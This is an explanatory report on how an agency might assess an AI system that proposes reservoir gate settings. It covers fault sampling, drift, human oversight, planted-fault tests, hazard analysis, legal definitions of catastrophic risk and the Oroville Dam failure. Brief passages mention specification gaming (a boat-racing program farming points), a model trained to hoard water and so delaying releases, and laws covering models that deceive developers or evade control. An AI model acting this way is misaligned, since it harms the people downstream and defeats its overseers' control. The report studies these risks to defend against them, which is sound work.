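Records can be complete even when the control they describe doesn't work. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. He could still have truthfully recorded on a form that a human had reviewed the document. At the reservoir, an assessor would similarly need to check that the gate moved to the setting the operator approved, rather than to an earlier or later proposal.

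This is why the table includes an attempt to defeat the approval control. If the gate controller accepts an unapproved command during the test, the control has failed, even if the log looks in order. Assessors should also look into odd patterns, such as approvals from someone who was off duty or 20 approvals in the same minute.

One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. An agency can reduce this problem by having someone outside the control room draw the samples and run the tests, but that person still works for the agency.

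### How many faults can a clean sample hide?

The agency has to define a fault before it can measure performance. For the reservoir, a fault could be a proposal that breaks a written operating rule, such as the limit on downstream flow, or differs from the right setting by more than a stated amount.

The right setting is often hard to know. Rao and colleagues list missing "ground truth", meaning reliable correct answers to compare a system with, among the main barriers to monitoring. These answers may come late, cost too much or never exist. At the reservoir, the water level sometimes shows within hours whether a release was too large. When it doesn't, two engineers could each work out a setting from the original readings. They shouldn't see the AI's proposal first, since it might influence them.

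Suppose the engineers check 300 proposals, drawn at random from the whole year, and find no faults. The true fault rate could still be above zero. If a fraction *p* of all proposals is faulty, the chance that 300 random ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the sample contains no faults, the fault rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. With 35,040 proposals a year, there could still be about 350 faulty ones, or nearly one a day.

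If a sample of *n* cases contains no faults, the limit is about 3/*n*. To bring it down to 0.1%, or 35 faulty proposals a year, the engineers would have to check about 3,000 proposals without finding a fault. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours instead of 25. If they found one fault among the original 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or about 550 faulty proposals a year.

These limits describe the past year's proposals taken together. They don't give the likelihood of a dam disaster, because estimating the likelihood of very rare events requires other kinds of evidence.

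### Good averages and rare conditions

A random sample mostly contains ordinary moments. Suppose the reservoir's year looked like this:

| Condition | Proposals in the year | Expected number in a random sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 33,000 | 282.5 |
| Heavy rain | 1,848 | 15.8 |
| Flood | 192 | 1.6 |

There is about a one-in-five chance that the sample contains no flood proposals. If it contains 16 heavy-rain proposals and all are sound, the fault rate in heavy rain could still be as high as 17%. The engineers should therefore sample each condition separately. They can check every flood proposal, because two days of flood produce only 192. They should also report faults by severity. Otherwise, a gate opening that is slightly too small on a dry day would count the same as one that floods a campsite.

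Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can have a good average safety record and still have a serious weakness. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

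On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and on 11 November barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

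Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so an assessment based only on its count of injury crashes would have missed them. Even if a closure had led to a crash, one crash would barely change an average over 270 million miles. The average is good evidence about ordinary driving, which is most of what the cars do, but it can't show how they handle a closed lane.

Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to corrective measures, but according to the department the cars kept entering construction zones. An assessment should therefore test whether last year's fixes work, rather than just record them. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Likewise, if a reservoir's supplier replaced the model in May, it is hard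 to judge the new model from proposals made in January.

### Measuring drift

Drift can begin in the inputs, as when a sensor ages or the climate gets wetter, or in the system, after an update. It can also begin in the relation between the two. If silt builds up behind the dam, the same water level means less stored water, so a setting that was right five years ago may now be wrong.

Like a drift alarm, a yearly drift test needs a reference period and a limit. Participants in the NIST workshops called these baselines and "deviation thresholds". The reference period should come from a similar season, or normal seasonal changes will trigger the alarm.

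One common measure is the population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several groups. If a group's share was *b* in the reference period and is *a* now, the group contributes (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*), and the index is the sum of the contributions. For the reservoir's proposed gate openings, it might come out like this:

| Proposed opening | Last year | This year | Contribution |
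|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Medium | 25% | 28% | 0.003 |
| Large | 5% | 12% | 0.061 |

The total is about 0.08. Under a widely used rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 counts as stable, so this system would pass even though the share of large openings has more than doubled. The agency should set a separate limit for the group that could do the most damage.

The index also doesn't distinguish a wet year from a broken model, but rerunning the agency's standard test cases, perhaps 200 recorded situations with agreed answers, can help. If the system's answers change, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while faults in live use increase, the cause is more likely the reservoir, the sensors or the weather.

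### Overrides and near misses

Every time an operator rejects a proposal, the log should record the proposed setting, the setting the operator chose instead and the reason. An engineer can then judge which setting was better. Without this review, the number of overrides means little, because a low number could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking its proposals.

Suppose the operators overrode 420 proposals in the year. The clean sample is consistent with at most about 350 faulty proposals, so at least about 70 of the overrides probably rejected a sound one. A few of those 70 may have put a worse setting in its place. The assessor should also check whether the overrides cluster in one month, on one shift or with one operator.

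A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a dangerous proposal that someone stopped at the last moment. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they give an assessor more evidence, but counts of injuries or damage leave them out. Assessors depend on people to report them. Workshop participants told NIST that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and an operator who expects blame for a near miss has even less.

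To investigate any of these events, the assessor must be able to trace one gate movement from the sensor reading through the proposal and approval to the command. This can be hard when each step is recorded in a different system. Rao and colleagues name fragmented logs as the main barrier to monitoring infrastructure. If one machine's clock runs four minutes slow, an approval can appear to have come after the gate moved.

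### Repeated trials

Many AI systems, especially those built on language models, can give different answers to the same question, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem on easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked 18 models 544 questions, six times each, in groups of four closely related versions. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure.

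Small differences grew under repetition. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%. On the stricter measure they got 92.4% and 63.0%. (Refusals to answer, which counted as failures, account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.)

If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Giving it four tries instead of one raised its score by 0.1 points. Other models were more erratic. GPT-6 Luna, for example, was right 74.8% of the time on one try but got at least one of four tries right 85.4% of the time.

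An operator needs to know whether its system's errors are erratic or consistent. It can catch erratic errors by running each case twice and sending any disagreement to a person. This check will miss a mistake the system makes every time, because both runs will agree.

When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four related versions, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about similar cases than one might hope. The reservoir agency could take 100 recorded situations, make four slightly different versions of each, for example by changing the water level by a centimetre, and run each version four times. These 1,600 runs are inexpensive and don't involve the actual gate. The useful result is the number of situations in which all 16 proposals were acceptable.

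The percentages themselves don't apply to a reservoir, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed and gave the models no tools. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, which would matter to the agency mainly if its system read a water gauge from a camera.

### Do people catch the errors?

The agency relies on its operators to stop any remaining faulty proposals. Many organisations do the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

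Wrong suggestions from an AI system can severely reduce the accuracy of the people checking them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers first showed ten cases with correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong. A product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long.

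Other studies found that people followed incorrect AI advice much less often. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), bad AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while good advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the general public did so in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

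How often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without applying the rules for the task. At a reservoir, operators might notice a gate opening of 500% but miss one that breaks a seasonal limit on flow. The participants were online workers with brief instructions, so trained operators should do better on the rules, but the agency would need to check that.

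The direction of an error can also affect how well people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to calculate. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair one if the wrong mark was attributed to an AI. That figure is a regression estimate, and the raw averages, about 1.4 and 1.6 points, are closer together. When the mark was too generous, the attribution made no significant difference. Perhaps a strict machine seems more credible than a lenient one. If so, operators may be slower to question a cautious-looking proposal to keep the gate shut, even when the reservoir is nearly full and the gate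 should be opened.

An assessment can't establish that human oversight works just by asking operators whether they check carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. In a preliminary study of everyday AI use with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often happened without the person noticing.

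Models also usually give wrong answers without expressing doubt. In Kelly and colleagues' test, an AI judge found expressions of doubt in only 19% of the failed cases it examined, and a second AI judge found them in 13%. But people and models tended to struggle with different tasks. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, but did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. A human reviewer can therefore help even when the model is more accurate overall.

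### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The reservoir agency can test its operators directly by inserting 50 faulty proposals among the real ones over the year, about one a week, and counting how many the operators reject.

If an operator approves a planted fault, the software must immediately block the command and substitute the real proposal. A simulator avoids the risk of carrying out a faulty command, but operators in a simulator know that someone is testing them. The planted faults should cover nights and weekends, openings that are too large and too small, and violations of operating rules as well as obvious slips. They should also be rare, because people who expect a fault every few minutes are likely to look harder than people who see one a week.

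If the operators catch 45 of the 50, their measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. They would be very unlikely to catch 45 or more if their true rate were below 78%, or 45 or fewer if it were above 97%.

The five misses deserve more attention than the average. If the operators caught 8 of the 12 planted faults that broke an operating rule, and 37 of the other 38, their catch rate for rule violations would be 67%, with an interval from 35% to 90%. The agency would know that it probably has a weakness there, but not how bad it is. It also can't rank individual operators, because one who catches all ten of her planted faults could still have a true catch rate as low as 69%.

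The assessor should also count how many sound proposals the operators rejected. An operator who rejects everything would catch all 50 planted faults but be useless in the job. Beck and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake and found that people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but rejected more correct suggestions. The sceptics were still more accurate overall.

Approval times are a weaker substitute for such a test. An average of eight seconds is a bad sign if reading a proposal takes 30. But an average long enough for reading doesn't prove that reviewers noticed errors, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones.

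### Putting the two results together

The agency can use its clean sample of 300 proposals and the 90% catch rate to estimate how many faulty settings reach the gate each year. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, about 350 proposals a year are faulty and the operators miss 22% of them, so roughly 76 faulty settings reach the gate, or three every two weeks. If the operators caught 90% of those 350, as measured, the figure would be 35. The true number could also be zero, since the engineers found no faults in the sample.

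So the agency has good evidence that faulty settings don't reach the gate every day. (Its confidence in the figure of 76 is slightly lower than 95%, because either limit could be wrong.) But the calculation rests on assumptions that the two tests don't check:

- The engineers recognise a fault when they see one. If they spot only 80% of them, the limit of 350 becomes about 435.
- Real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. The agency can only plant faults that someone there has thought of.
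- The operators have information that the AI lacks. If a jammed sensor gives both of them the same wrong water level, the AI will propose the wrong setting and the operators will approve it.

The jammed sensor is the most worrying because it is a common cause, one fault that disables several safeguards at once. If all 350 faults came from sensors like this, operators could miss nearly all of them, whatever their catch rate in the planted test. The agency can look for this weakness by planting faults in the displayed readings as well as in the proposals, and by checking whether operators compare the readings with a separate gauge.

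The two results are also weak evidence about floods. The random sample probably contained one or two flood proposals, and the operators may have faced no planted faults during a flood. Three wrong settings in a row during a flood could kill people, even though seventy-six slightly wrong ones spread over dry days might do no harm.

### What to change in the oversight

The most obvious change to make at the reservoir is to reduce the number of approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, two AI companies, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, because people get used to them and approve without looking. The operators get 96 prompts a day, most of which propose almost no change, so they could easily form this habit. The agency could ask for approval only when a proposal would move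 the gate by more than a set amount, and review smaller adjustments in batches. But many small movements in one direction add up, so the limit should also apply to the total over several hours.

Rejecting a proposal should also be easy. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type the correct figure after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. An agency that fears missed faults more than false alarms should let an operator hold the gate in place with one click and explain later. Holding the gate may be dangerous in a flood, though, so the console also needs a quick way to call an engineer. Bonuses are less promising, since offering the most accurate 10% of participants extra money made no consistent difference, although the sum was only 75 pence.

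*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors from its outputs alone. For the reservoir, this suggests showing the operator the readings behind each proposal, a separate measurement of the water level, and the downstream flow the new setting would cause. After any such change, the agency needs to plant faults again, because the 90% applies only to the old console and routine.

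## Which disasters should the assessment look for, and how are they found?

Sampling and planted faults show how a system handles conditions the agency already expects. The third part of the SB 833 assessment concerns disasters that may never have happened. An assessor has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count, and then needs a method for working out how the AI system could help cause it.

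An assessment that defines disaster too narrowly can leave out serious risks. In 2014 a team reviewing Oroville Dam in California described how its main spillway could fail, but dropped the scenario because they thought it wouldn't lead to an uncontrolled release of the reservoir. The spillway failed in 2017, and nearly 188,000 people had to evacuate.

### What counts as a disaster?

AGORA's text of SB 833 lists mass casualties and damage above $500,000 after the word "including", so they are examples of the risks an assessor must look for, and smaller risks still belong in the assessment. SB 53 instead uses its threshold to define catastrophic risk, so a developer's assessments under that law needn't consider anything below it.

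| Text | People | Property damage | How harm adds up | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | "Mass casualty events", undefined | Above $500,000 | Not stated | Any risk from operating the system |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | Above $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Four "dangerous capabilities" |
| SB 53 as passed, and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Above $1 billion | One incident | Three listed kinds |
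| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more injured or ill | Above $1 billion | People: one event or 12 months; property: 12 months | Any harm from a frontier model |

The property-damage threshold is $500,000 in SB 833 and $1 billion in SB 53. If the reservoir's gate opened too far and wrecked one pumping station, the damage could easily pass $500,000. To reach $1 billion, the flood would have to destroy the equivalent of 2,000 houses worth $500,000 each.

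The list of events in SB 53 matters even more to an operator than the numbers. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same list.

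Suppose the reservoir's AI system is built on a frontier model. The system underestimates a storm and proposes keeping the gate shut, an operator agrees, and the flood kills 60 people. The death toll is above the threshold, but the event almost certainly isn't on the list, because nobody made a weapon, the model didn't evade control, and a forecasting error isn't equivalent to murder or assault. The definition therefore leaves out one of the most ordinary ways AI could cause an infrastructure disaster.

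The July 2025 draft was wider in some respects. It included models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A model that helped a human hacker open the gates would have counted then, but probably doesn't now, because the final text requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. The committee's September analysis of the bill lists more than a dozen changes made to address opponents' concerns. Nearly all of them narrowed the bill, though lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened it.

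The draft also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which the final law doesn't mention. The omission matters when one cause does a little harm in each of many places. Suppose a faulty update to one developer's model causes chlorine errors at 40 water agencies over six months, and three people die at each. The total is 120 deaths, but no single event comes near 50. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so lawyers could argue that the update was one, but they would still have to fit it into the list.

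The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill published by the Future of Life Institute, deals with this problem by adding up the harm from one developer's models over any 12 months. The 120 deaths would count, and so would a "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure, even if nobody died. But the bill would make developers pay for harm after it happens and wouldn't require anyone to look for it beforehand, so each of the 40 agencies would still see only its own three deaths.

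Neither California nor New York counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage. A company worth $1 trillion loses $20 billion if its shares fall by 2%, which could happen after an embarrassing failure that hurts nobody. Without this exclusion, large companies could easily cross the $1 billion threshold through such failures. The drawback is that if an AI system set off a crash in share prices, the losses wouldn't count, even if they wiped out many people's savings.

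Near misses are mostly left out too. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the July draft counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as one. The final law counts such access only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model still counts without an injury if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the reservoir rose to ten centimetres below the top of the dam and then fell, that might be the agency's most informative event of the year, but it would meet none of these definitions.

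High thresholds suit a law that decides which companies must publish what, because they limit paperwork. They work badly for sorting scenarios, because nobody knows how bad a scenario could get until someone has worked through it. The reservoir agency would do better to look for anything that could kill or seriously injure one person, cause $500,000 of damage, or cut off the town's water for a day, and then rank what it finds. It should also total the harm from each cause and keep near misses on the list.

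### A hazard analysis of the reservoir

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen because a part breaks, but also when every part works and an instruction is wrong for the circumstances. The second kind is a particular worry with AI, because software can do exactly what its designers built it to do and still cause a flood.

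The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. For the reservoir, these are death or injury, damage to property, and loss of the town's water supply. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions:

- H1: the water rises above the dam's safe maximum level;
- H2: the river below the dam carries more water than its channel can hold, or rises faster than people can get out of the way;
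- H3: the reservoir holds too little water for the town.

Heavy rain isn't a hazard in this sense, because the agency can't control it.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives instructions, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. The AI system sends proposals to the operator, the operator sends approvals to the gate controller, and the controller drives the motor. Sensors send the water level back to the AI system and the operator. The diagram should also include the managers who write the operating rules and the supplier who sends software updates, since a bad rule or update could also cause a wrong gate setting.

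In the third step, the analysts take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities. For the instruction "open the gate further", they might find:

| How the instruction goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The gate opens further when the river below is already full | H2 |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The gate stays as it is while a flood fills the reservoir | H1 |
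| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gate opens before the siren has cleared a campsite | H2 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The gate stays open for two days after the flood has passed | H3 |

Each example includes the circumstances because they determine whether opening the gate is safe. A test that scores proposals one at a time could easily miss the cases in the last two rows, since each proposal may look reasonable on its own.

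An action that lasted too long caused an accident at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric project in December 2005. The project pumps water up to a high reservoir and later lets it run down to make electricity. During the final pumping cycle, water spilled over the top of the upper reservoir and breached it. More than a billion gallons escaped, injuring people and causing significant damage, according to FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, licenses hydroelectric dams that the federal government doesn't own.

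The analysts repeat the exercise for the other instructions, such as closing the gate, approving or rejecting a proposal, and installing an update. Rejecting a proposal can be dangerous, even though it sounds cautious. If an operator rejects "open further" during a flood, the result is the one described in the second row of the table.

### From an unsafe action to its causes

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. If the gate stays as it is while a flood fills the reservoir, the possible causes include:

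- the level sensor has jammed;
- the rain forecast stopped updating six hours ago, and the console doesn't show its age;
- the supplier trained the model on 20 years of data without a flood this large, and its proposals are too small;
- the supplier trained the model to store as much water as possible, so it delays opening the gate;
- the operator approves the opening, but the storm has cut the power to the motor;
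- an attacker has replaced the sensor readings with yesterday's.

The fourth cause is a version of a well-known problem in AI, in which a system reaches the goal its designers set in a way they didn't want. In its analysis of SB 833, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a program that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race.

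A disaster can also happen when all the equipment works and everyone follows the rules. Suppose the agency's rules limit the flow downstream, and the supplier built that limit into the AI system. In an extreme flood, the right decision may be to exceed the limit for a few hours, because a dam that overflows could collapse. The AI system never proposes this, so the operator sees a proposal that obeys every rule and approves it. An engineer who later checked the proposals against the written rules would find no fault.

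For each cause, the analysts write down a safeguard and a way to test it. The agency could guard against the jammed sensor by installing a second gauge with its own power supply and setting an alarm for when the two readings differ by more than ten centimetres. It could test the alarm by disconnecting one of the gauges. To prepare for the power cut, staff could practise opening the gate by hand and time how long it takes.

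That time determines whether the safeguard is useful. Suppose the reservoir has room for 3 million cubic metres, and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 200 cubic metres a second. The reservoir will be full in 4 hours and 10 minutes. If an engineer needs 90 minutes to reach the dam and an hour to open the gate by hand, someone has to notice the problem within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The AI system will make six more proposals in that time. A drift alarm that runs once a day would probably be too late.

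STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Its results also depend on what the analysts know. A team that wrongly believes the sensor can't jam will leave the jam off the list, so the team should include operators, someone who maintains the equipment, and someone who understands the model.

### Failure-mode tables and bow-ties

A failure-mode table starts from the system's components instead of the losses. Analysts list every component, such as the sensor, the motor and the network link, and write down how each could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. The method is thorough for equipment and easy to repeat each year. However, it usually considers one failure at a time, and it has no obvious place to record harm that occurs when no component fails, such as when everyone obeys a flow limit that is unsafe.

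A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, such as "the reservoir overflows", with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Safeguards are drawn across each path. The diagram works well for showing a manager which paths have only one safeguard, but it can miss that safeguards drawn separately could all fail from the same cause, such as a jammed sensor.

The agency could use STPA to find the scenarios, a failure-mode table to check the equipment, and a bow-tie diagram for each of the three or four worst cases. A small agency that has the resources for only one method should probably choose STPA if its main concern is the AI system rather than old machinery.

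### Five kinds of scenario to cover

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 833 uses three categories of risk from an international report on general-purpose AI: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as single points of failure. An operator needs categories more specific to its own work, which it can use to check whether its hazard analysis has left anything out.

| Kind | Example at the reservoir | What the assessor should ask |
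|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The model treats a record flood like a wet week | Which conditions has nobody tested? |
| Attack on the system | Someone outside alters the level readings or sends commands in an operator's name | Could an attacker cause harm without touching the model? |
| Misuse by an insider | A technician switches off the approval requirement and deletes the log entry | Can one person change both the controls and the record? |
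| Failure across connected systems | A dam upstream uses the same wrong forecast and releases its water at the same time | What else relies on the same data, supplier, power or network? |
| Sudden loss of a service | The supplier's servers fail in a storm, and nobody has set the gate without them for two years | How long can the agency cope without the system? |

An attack and a malfunction can produce the same wrong gate setting, but they need different safeguards. A second sensor protects well against a random fault. It helps much less against an attacker who can reach both sensors through one network, and who will choose the worst moment. With an insider, the difficulty is that the person has a legitimate reason to be there. The agency can require two people to approve any change to the gate's limits, and send a copy of the log to a place that neither of them can alter. (Outsiders can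 also use a general-purpose model to plan an attack, but an operator can't do much about that except defend its own equipment.)

Failures across connected systems are the hardest to find from inside one organisation. Each of the two dams might pass its own assessment, because each release would be safe on its own. The agencies need to compare their emergency plans and check whether forecasts they treat as independent come from the same weather model. In an analysis of a bill on certifying AI, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that relying too heavily on AI in infrastructure or emergency response could lead to cascading failures in unusual circumstances.

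A safety measure can also cause the sudden loss of a service. If an assessor finds a dangerous fault and the agency switches the AI system off during a flood, the operators have to do a job they may have half forgotten. The analysts should therefore ask when switching off would be unsafe, as they would for any other instruction. A sensible test is to turn the system off for an eight-hour shift on a quiet day, with an engineer watching, and see how well the operators set the gate.

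### What the reviews at Oroville missed

The California Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest dam in the United States. The main spillway is a long concrete chute with gates at the top. The emergency spillway is a concrete wall, or weir. When the lake is high enough, water runs over the wall onto a natural hillside.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which the department convened on FERC's orders, reconstructed what happened in February 2017. On 7 February, water forced its way through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the concrete slab. The current then tore into the weak rock underneath. (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes*, a report by a separate panel that FERC convened, think part of the slab may first have sunk into a hollow where water had washed the soil away.)

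Staff closed the gates to inspect the damage, and the lake rose. When the spillway was used again, managers limited the flow because debris in the river threatened to flood the power station. Engineers and geologists advised against this. The lake then went over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. Water only 1.6 feet deep at the weir eroded the hillside so quickly that the authorities ordered the evacuation.

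The department, the state's dam regulator and FERC had inspected the dam once or twice a year. Outside consultants had reviewed it about every five years since 1973, and in 2004, 2009 and 2014 teams had searched for ways it could fail. After the spillway failed, the California Department of Water Resources' page *DSOD Inspection Reports* stated that all previous state, federal and independent inspections had found the dam and its spillways safe to operate.

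When the spillway first operated in 1969, inspectors saw large flows from the drains under the chute and called them "mystifying". The concrete above the drains had also cracked. Later inspectors repeatedly recorded both warning signs as normal. The five-year reviews tended to look for changes since the last review, so they were poorly suited to finding a weakness that had existed from the start.

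Reviewers also believed that the rock would erode little, which the original records contradicted. A 1962 geology report described deep, irregular weathering and warned that weathered rock would erode faster. In 2005, after environmental groups questioned the emergency spillway, a department memo called it "a safe and stable structure founded on bedrock that will not erode", but borehole records attached to the memo showed areas of fairly deep weathering. A 2009 study assumed that only three or four feet of material could wash away, although its table listed soil and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep. The 2014 team, which had no specialist in spillway design or failure, accepted the department's view.

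That team essentially identified both failures but ruled them out, largely because they seemed unlikely to release the reservoir. The Independent Forensic Team thinks this judgement may have been correct for the main spillway. The chute could fail without releasing the lake, but the damage left the department with fewer safe ways to release water during a storm. The reviewers missed this danger because they tested each scenario against one final outcome.

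Repairs could have been another clue. The department repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013, and treated at least the last two repairs as routine maintenance, so it didn't ask the regulators to approve them. In 2014 the reviewers concluded the chute was in good condition. They may have thought the repairs they saw had lasted five years, when some were only a year old.

Hendron and colleagues also blame the department's attitude to regulation. In its internal safety assessments, the department measured success largely by whether staff met deadlines, and the panel called the result a compliance programme rather than a safety programme. Apart from routine maintenance, the department apparently did only what its regulators told it to.

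The Independent Forensic Team acknowledges that both investigations had the benefit of hindsight. It can't prove that a better review would have prevented the failure, but it thinks a thorough one would probably have connected the evidence. That seems fair, because the evidence was already in the files. The team also concluded that more frequent physical inspections probably wouldn't have helped, which is a reason to doubt that repeating the same assessment more often would make AI safe.

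### How the federal rules changed

FERC rewrote its rules on outside reviews of dams in December 2021, effective 11 April 2022. The reviews still take place every five years, but they now alternate between two kinds, so each dam has one of each kind every ten years.

A periodic inspection covers the previous five years. According to FERC's staff presentation *Docket No. RM20-9*, it includes a visit, a close look at trends in the monitoring data, and a check for signs that a known type of failure has begun. A comprehensive assessment adds a detailed review of the original design, the engineering calculations and the construction history, followed by a new search for possible failures and a risk analysis.

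FERC also now reviews the qualifications of a whole team, where it used to approve the résumé of an individual consultant, because at many dams one person won't have all the necessary expertise. Some commenters wanted lighter requirements for the less hazardous parts of a project. FERC refused, saying that "all project works function as a system" and that a minor part can damage a major one.

These changes match the findings closely. It's hard to say whether they work, because the first full ten-year cycle under the new rules can't finish before 2032. The Independent Forensic Team had also criticised the failure searches. It said that describing a failure as one chain of events can oversimplify it when several parts interact, and that the searches didn't explicitly consider an organisation's culture or who makes its decisions. The team suggested adding methods from other industries. STPA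 is a reasonable candidate, since its diagram can include managers and their instructions, but it wouldn't have corrected a false belief about the rock.

### What a yearly AI review should do differently

SB 833 would have required the same four-part assessment every year, and a busy employee would have been tempted to just update last year's document. An agency could instead alternate, as FERC does, between a lighter review and a full one that starts again from the original evidence. FERC's ten years between full reviews would be far too long for most AI systems. A full review every third year might suit a stable system, with an extra one whenever the agency replaces the model or gives it new powers.

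In a full review, the team should write its own hazard analysis before reading the previous one, and then compare the two. At least some team members should be new. The team should also work from raw records, such as sensor calibrations, override logs and test results, because a summary may omit unfavorable details. At Oroville Dam, the final geology report left out the detailed borehole logs that earlier reports had included.

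The agency also needs a list of the scenarios it has dismissed. For each, it should give the reason, the evidence, who last checked that evidence, and what would make the reason invalid. An entry might read: "The AI system moves the gate without approval. This scenario was dismissed because the gate controller refuses unapproved commands. The controller was last tested in March. The scenario should be reopened if anyone changes the controller's software." When a dismissal rests on a single belief, as it did with the rock, the assessor should check that belief first.

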